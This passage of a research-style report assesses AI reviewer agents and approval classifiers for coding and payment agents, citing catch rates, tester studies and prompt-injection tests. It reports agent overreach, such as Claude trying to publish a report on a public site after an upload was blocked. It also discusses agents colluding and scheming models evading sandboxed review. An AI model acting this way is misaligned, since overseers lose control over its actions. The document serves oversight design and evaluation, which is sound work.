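The source of the training labels also matters. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model gained more when the two were less alike at the start, even after they corrected for the difference in accuracy. If a company uses the preparer's own model to label the training examples, the reviewer may therefore learn little and could pick up the preparer's mistakes. Confirmed outcomes, such as payments the company had to recover, are better examples but much rarer.

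**Rule-based checks.** A program that compares two account numbers doesn't share a language model's reading habits. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the developers' hidden tests served as such an outside check. After each failed request, the agent received only a message that verification had failed and was allowed one repair attempt. The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. Starting again on the same code without the message did not help. A single message naming the failing test helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message, so a payment rule should report "account differs from the register" instead of only "rejected".

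The repairs also increased the share of chains in which working code broke, by 3 to 9 percentage points. If the preparer's model writes the rules, they may contain the preparer's misunderstanding. Cuadron and Gupta found that the agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of an unnoticed error.

**Human review.** An employee can phone the supplier or remember that the company cancelled the order last week. That gives human errors more varied causes than the errors of two copies of a model. People still miss a great deal. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites trials in which scientific reviewers checked papers with planted errors. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and in another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. At five minutes per payment, checking 10,000 payments a year would also take more than 800 hours. (The next section compares people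 with model-based reviewers on agents' actions.)

### Measuring the overlap before relying on it

The company can estimate *r* for its own reviewers by collecting wrong drafts, having both reviewers judge each one separately, and counting how many get past both. With 200 wrong drafts and a 10% miss rate for each reviewer, it should expect about two joint misses if the reviewers are independent and 11 if *r* is 0.5. Even a test this small would usually distinguish the two cases.

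As many of the drafts as possible should contain errors that the preparer actually made. Errors an employee invents may be easier for the reviewer to catch, because they don't come from the model's blind spots. The company also has to repeat the test when either agent gets a new model, since an update could make the two more alike.

Testing can't support claims of extreme reliability. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when the required failure rates are extremely low. To show that two payment reviewers jointly miss only one wrong draft in a million, the company would need to test them on millions of wrong drafts. It is safer to assume that their misses are somewhat correlated than to multiply their miss rates and trust the result.

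### Coordination between author and reviewer

Two agents can make the same error without communicating or sharing a goal. A separate risk is that they coordinate, combining their permissions to do something the company forbids. Separate credentials ensure that a payment needs both agents, but they can't ensure that the reviewer rejects a payment it should reject.

Two copies of a model may be able to coordinate without exchanging messages. They tend to respond alike to the same situation, so each copy's own response is a fair guide to what the other will do. Goel and colleagues mention, without testing it, that similarity between agents could improve cooperation but could also help them scheme together.

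The value *r* describes how often two reviewers make the same honest mistakes, so a low *r* does not protect against coordination and a high *r* is not evidence of it. Using models from two developers makes it less likely that both acquired the same unwanted goal in training, but both could still follow the same hidden instruction. Restricting the draft to a few fixed fields leaves less room for such an instruction to pass from the preparer to the reviewer.

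The company can also send a random sample of drafts to a substitute reviewer, such as an employee or another developer's model, without informing either agent. If the usual reviewer often approves drafts that the substitute rejects for good reason, someone should investigate. The cause may be a shared blind spot rather than coordination, but the company would want to replace the reviewer in either case.

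## How well reviewer agents perform in use

OpenAI and Anthropic have published error rates for the reviewer agents in their coding products. The figures cover coding rather than payments, and most come from the company that makes the product. They are still a better basis for planning than guessed miss rates and false denial rates.

### Auto-review in April 2026

Codex's Auto-review decides only on requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex agents inside OpenAI.

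| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed in the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the agents would have interrupted their users 720 times instead of three. Auto-review is therefore much more convenient, but the snapshot doesn't show how many of the approved or unreviewed actions were harmful. The seven refusals may not have prevented any harm either. On a sample of requests that users had approved, Auto-review approved 99.1%. At that rate, it would refuse six or seven of 720 harmless requests.

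OpenAI measured safety on synthetic cases because its real traffic contains few dangerous actions. Auto-review refused 90.3% of the overreach cases, which included unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It also refused 99.3% of the prompt injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. When OpenAI added destructive deletions and data tampering, the refusal rate for prompt injection fell to 90.2%. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough to refuse, and researchers often agreed. A payment company might disagree, because changing a supplier's account number is data tampering.

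On a third test, MonitoringBench, the reviewer scored 96.1%. Here OpenAI counted a case as caught if the reviewer would have refused any action in the sequence. This standard is easier to meet, because refusing an incidental step counts as much as refusing the harmful one.

OpenAI warns against treating Auto-review as a deterministic guarantee, which it doesn't expect systems of this kind to provide. Its testers misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have refused. OpenAI also doesn't offer Auto-review as protection against a scheming model, which strategically hides its aims. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed.

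### Auto mode's two stages

Auto mode matters more now than when Anthropic introduced it as an option. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan have started in auto mode since Claude Code version 2.1.283.

In the March 2026 version, the classifier works in two stages. The first returns a single word, block or allow, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the second stage reads the same input and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

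| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overreach missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only overturn a block, so it can't catch anything the first stage let through. It overturns nearly all the mistaken blocks and some of the correct ones.

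The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases also come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

Whether the second stage is worth having depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose the payment company processes 10,000 drafts a year, ten of them are wrong, and the coding error rates carry over. The second stage would then prevent about 809 good payments from being blocked, but it would let through roughly one more wrong payment. If an employee needs five minutes to clear a blocked payment, the company would save about 67 hours a year. A programmer would accept that trade. A company that could lose 48,000 euros on one payment would probably do better using only the first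 stage and having an employee check the payments it blocks.

For coding, both companies favour fewer false alarms. OpenAI says that practical considerations in deployment led it towards such settings for the code reviewer it trained for Codex. It also reports that giving this reviewer the whole repository and the ability to run code increased both the share of errors it found and the share of its complaints that were correct. Better evidence can therefore ease the trade-off between strictness and convenience.

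### A vague request read as consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague request as consent. In the "clean up the PR" case, the user never mentioned the action, a force-push that overwrites the code branch's history. The classifier can also treat earlier approval of a similar action as consent to the new one.

The classifier's instructions already define anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised. Anthropic tried to fix the remaining misses by rewording the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

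*Ajar* (2026), a study of how much privilege agent defences leave open, had Claude Code propose particular tool calls and recorded auto mode's verdicts. Auto mode blocked some of the calls when the instruction to make them was in the system prompt, but allowed every one when the same instruction was in the user's message. This is partly what Anthropic intended, since users may authorise risky actions. An exception is data exfiltration, which Anthropic has put in a category that the classifier should never approve, and administrators can add others.

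In the payment system, an employee might write "please get this supplier sorted out before Friday". A reviewer could read that as consent to pay one invoice, pay several or update the supplier's bank details. The company can avoid this ambiguity by having employees specify the invoice and the action on a form. Ordinary code can then check whether the draft matches the request, so the reviewer doesn't have to interpret the employee's wording.

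Consent also doesn't make an action correct. If an employee clearly asks for invoice 2207 to be paid and the preparer drafts a payment for the wrong amount, a reviewer that mainly checks what the user permitted may not object. The coding experiment by Cuadron and Gupta in the previous section tested correctness instead, and reviewers told the right implementation from the wrong one in only 4 to 19% of the matched pairs. A good score on Anthropic's or OpenAI's tests therefore doesn't show that a reviewer will notice a wrong figure.

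### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. For a typical user, the relevant comparison is with the review people actually do.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured, and the dangerous command never ran. Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

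Anthropic also reported that auto mode caught 800 commands that the testers missed, while the testers caught six that auto mode missed. The rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Both missed the same 110 commands. If their misses were independent, the expected overlap would be about 100 (910 × 116 / 1,053). The two-reviewer formula from the previous section gives a correlation of only about 0.09.

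Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. The testers add so little mainly because they refused so few commands overall. If their misses had been fully independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, and detection would still have reached only 90.5%. They actually caught six. The shortfall may mean that the same commands look harmless to models and to people, though it could also come from a few commands that appeared in many sessions.

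The study measured misses but not false denials, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. The dangerous commands also replaced prompts in the middle of unrelated work, which probably made them easy to catch for a classifier that compares each action with the user's request. Real overreach arises from the request itself, and the March version missed 17% of those cases.

### Whether testers resemble owners

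The testers were not working on their own code, and approving a bad command had no consequences for them. Someone responsible for a live database or the company's bank account has a better reason to read the prompt. Knowing that the session was an evaluation could have made testers more careful or convinced them that nothing could go wrong.

Developers with real systems don't seem to be much more careful, though. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, without looking closely. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%.

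In the same survey, the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than other respondents for six of the seven kinds of action. Respondents who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were also more likely to approve without close review (70%, compared with 43% of the others). This second difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. The answers are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general.

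Human reviewers did far better in a second study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people who don't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach.

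Several differences could explain why Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount and the recipient. The session had 18 prompts instead of dozens, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants were often reminded that the assistant might do something unwanted. How often they caught overreach also depended on the action. Only 21% approved a public post saying the user was travelling, but 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport.

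The 13.6% figure therefore seems to apply mainly to long sessions of technical prompts, few of which are dangerous. An employee who approves a dozen payments a day, on a screen that shows the account in the draft beside the one in the register, may well do much better. Neither study involved payments of this kind, so the company should test this with planted errors.

Yan also tested a design in which a model allowed routine actions and referred the rest to the participant. The model referred all seven overreach actions, but the participants then approved 46% of them. Even a reviewer agent that detects every overreach action is of limited use if it can only refer them to a person who often approves them.

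### Approval fatigue

People also get worse at reviewing as they see more prompts. In Anthropic's tester study, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

In August, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it gave in March. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Unlike a plan, a single command often doesn't give users anything to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found this problem in a collection of 290 user reports of agents mishandling files. User review played a part in 105 of them. Automatic approval was involved in 80 and an uninformative prompt in 31, with some overlap. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

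Many users disable some or all permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`. Auto mode disables such broad rules because otherwise the riskiest commands would never reach the classifier.

Letting users write their own rules doesn't necessarily solve this. In a third version of Yan's study, participants chose in advance whether the assistant should be allowed to spend money, send messages, delete things or read private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the prompt appeared. They then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. The share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that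 was asked to approve every action.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. Software that turns a run of approvals into a standing permission could therefore make a tired user's mistakes permanent. For example, an employee's approval of 30 payments in a row to a supplier is a poor reason for the software to stop asking before it sends money to that supplier's new bank account.

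### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, rating each for severity and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those with auto mode.

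The comparison is hard to interpret because these are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose manual approval and auto mode each led to 63 seriously harmful sessions in 100,000, and the safety systems flagged all of them. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and about 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may do different work. The result is consistent with the tester study but adds only modest support to it.

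A statistic from Gusto, a payroll company and Anthropic customer, is even weaker evidence. About 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a denial, which Anthropic cites to show that the classifier is useful. But with a false denial rate of 0.4%, a harmless session with 26 reviewed actions has a 10% chance of at least one denial.

### Outside tests of both reviewers

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test prompt injection in Claude Code and Codex as they stood in July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and Anthropic did not see the scenarios beforehand. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

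| | With the reviewer | With permission checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Latest Claude models in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Anthropic paid for this test of a rival's product and published the result. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before publication, which Anthropic acknowledges could change the figures. The test also used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, so it left out the protections in each company's own browser tools.

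The table provides little evidence about how well auto mode's classifier works, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. In Codex, attacks succeeded about 70% less often in Auto-review mode than in Full Access mode, but Full Access also removes the sandbox, so the reduction can't be attributed to the reviewer alone. Even where no attacks succeeded, the true success rate for new scenarios of the same kind could be as high as 4%. This estimate counts only the 72 scenarios, because ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent tests.

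Weeks later, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. The attack shows that the 72 scenarios did not cover everything, though a single attack isn't enough to estimate an overall error rate.

Anthropic's other outside test, by Apollo Research, led to the fall in missed attacks from 12% to 7% described earlier. Anthropic never received some of the attacks in that test. Among these, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the attacks that Anthropic used to strengthen the classifier.

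An academic test from October 2026 is less favourable. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared auto mode with their own approver, Caper. Caper runs each command in a copy of the environment with no network access, then reports which files changed and what the command tried to contact to a model that decides whether to approve the command. If the model refuses, Caper restores the earlier state.

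The evaluation used two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which carrying out a reasonable-looking request causes harm. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which the harm is hidden inside a tool that the user asks the agent to run, and each is paired with an otherwise identical task in which the tool is harmless.

| | SABER tasks ending in harm | Hidden-harm tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
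|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, and the classifier ran on an OpenAI model instead of a Claude model, so these are not error rates for the product that Anthropic sells. The researchers also ran each task only once, and they built the winning system. But Caper and auto mode used the same agent and the same reviewer model, so the comparison is good evidence about what a reviewer should receive. A session transcript usually doesn't reveal what a hidden tool will do.

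Outside Claude Code, Caper's model was stricter without the report of effects but let more harm through. It blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, compared with 1.0% with the report, and 17.6% of the hidden-harm tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8%. When the model had to predict the effects instead of observing them, it still blocked 61.8% of the twins.

The study left out Auto-review because most of the harms occur inside the workspace, where the Codex sandbox lets the agent act without review. Auto-review's published catch rates don't apply to those actions.

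A company can't test a bank transfer by sending it and then reversing it, but its payment service could prepare the final order, look up earlier payments of the same invoice, and show both to the reviewer before any money is sent. The reviewer could then check the order and payment records directly instead of relying on the preparer's description.

### Time and money

Model review is fast and cheap. In the same study, Caper's model took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, and 95% of decisions took no more than 6.4 seconds. Model calls cost $0.019 per task, or slightly less ($0.017) without reports of effects. Reviewing 10,000 payments would therefore cost about $190, whereas an employee would need at least 800 hours.

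Auto mode keeps costs down by sending only flagged actions to its second stage, which can reuse most of the first stage's processing because the input is nearly identical. In August, Anthropic stopped charging individual and team subscribers for the classifier.

People decide quickly once they are looking at the prompt. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each decision when they approved all 18 actions. When the model referred only ten, they spent about 12 seconds on each, so removing 44% of the prompts saved 16% of the time. The bigger problem is that an agent working overnight has to wait until someone returns. That wait matters little for supplier payments, which are usually due in days or weeks.

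A review costs cents, so price is rarely a good reason to skip one. The company could afford to have a second reviewer from another developer check every payment. The main constraint would be the time employees spend on false denials.

### After a denial

After a denial, an agent usually tries something else. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials. But an alternative can also be worse than the original plan. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt.

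A strict reviewer needs a different limit on repeated denials, or agents doing harmless work will keep reaching it. Claude Code stops relying on the classifier after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. With the first stage's false denial rate of 8.5%, an agent doing only harmless work would reach 20 denials after about 235 reviewed actions. With both stages, it would take about 5,000.

When an agent reaches the limit on refusals, Claude Code ends the process if nobody is present. In an interactive session, it returns to manual approval, so a person then reviews an agent that the classifier has just refused three times. Anthropic's tester study suggests that this person may be much less likely than the classifier to stop the agent, unless the prompt clearly shows that the classifier blocked the earlier attempts and why.

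For payments, the service could attach the rejection to the invoice. If the reviewer rejects a 48,000-euro payment and the preparer then submits two 24,000-euro drafts for the same invoice, the service would send both drafts to an employee along with the rejection.

### When the reviewer is unavailable

A reviewer can also fail to answer, in which case Codex doesn't carry out the action. If auto mode isn't available when a Claude Code session starts, the session uses manual approval, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. Neither product lets the action through unreviewed, but Claude Code again relies on a person to read the prompts.

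Software can also record a review that never took place. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which one company's model reviews work by another's. Tests with deliberate faults showed that the system could count a cancelled review as completed. The researchers found and fixed three such ways the system could falsely report success, one of which they discovered only during live data collection.

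The payment service should therefore accept only an explicit approval that names the draft, and treat a timeout, an empty reply or a cancelled process as no decision. The company can test this by stopping the reviewer halfway through a decision and checking that the payment is still waiting. It should also set an alarm for payments that wait too long, because an employee facing a late-payment penalty may otherwise switch off the review to clear the queue.
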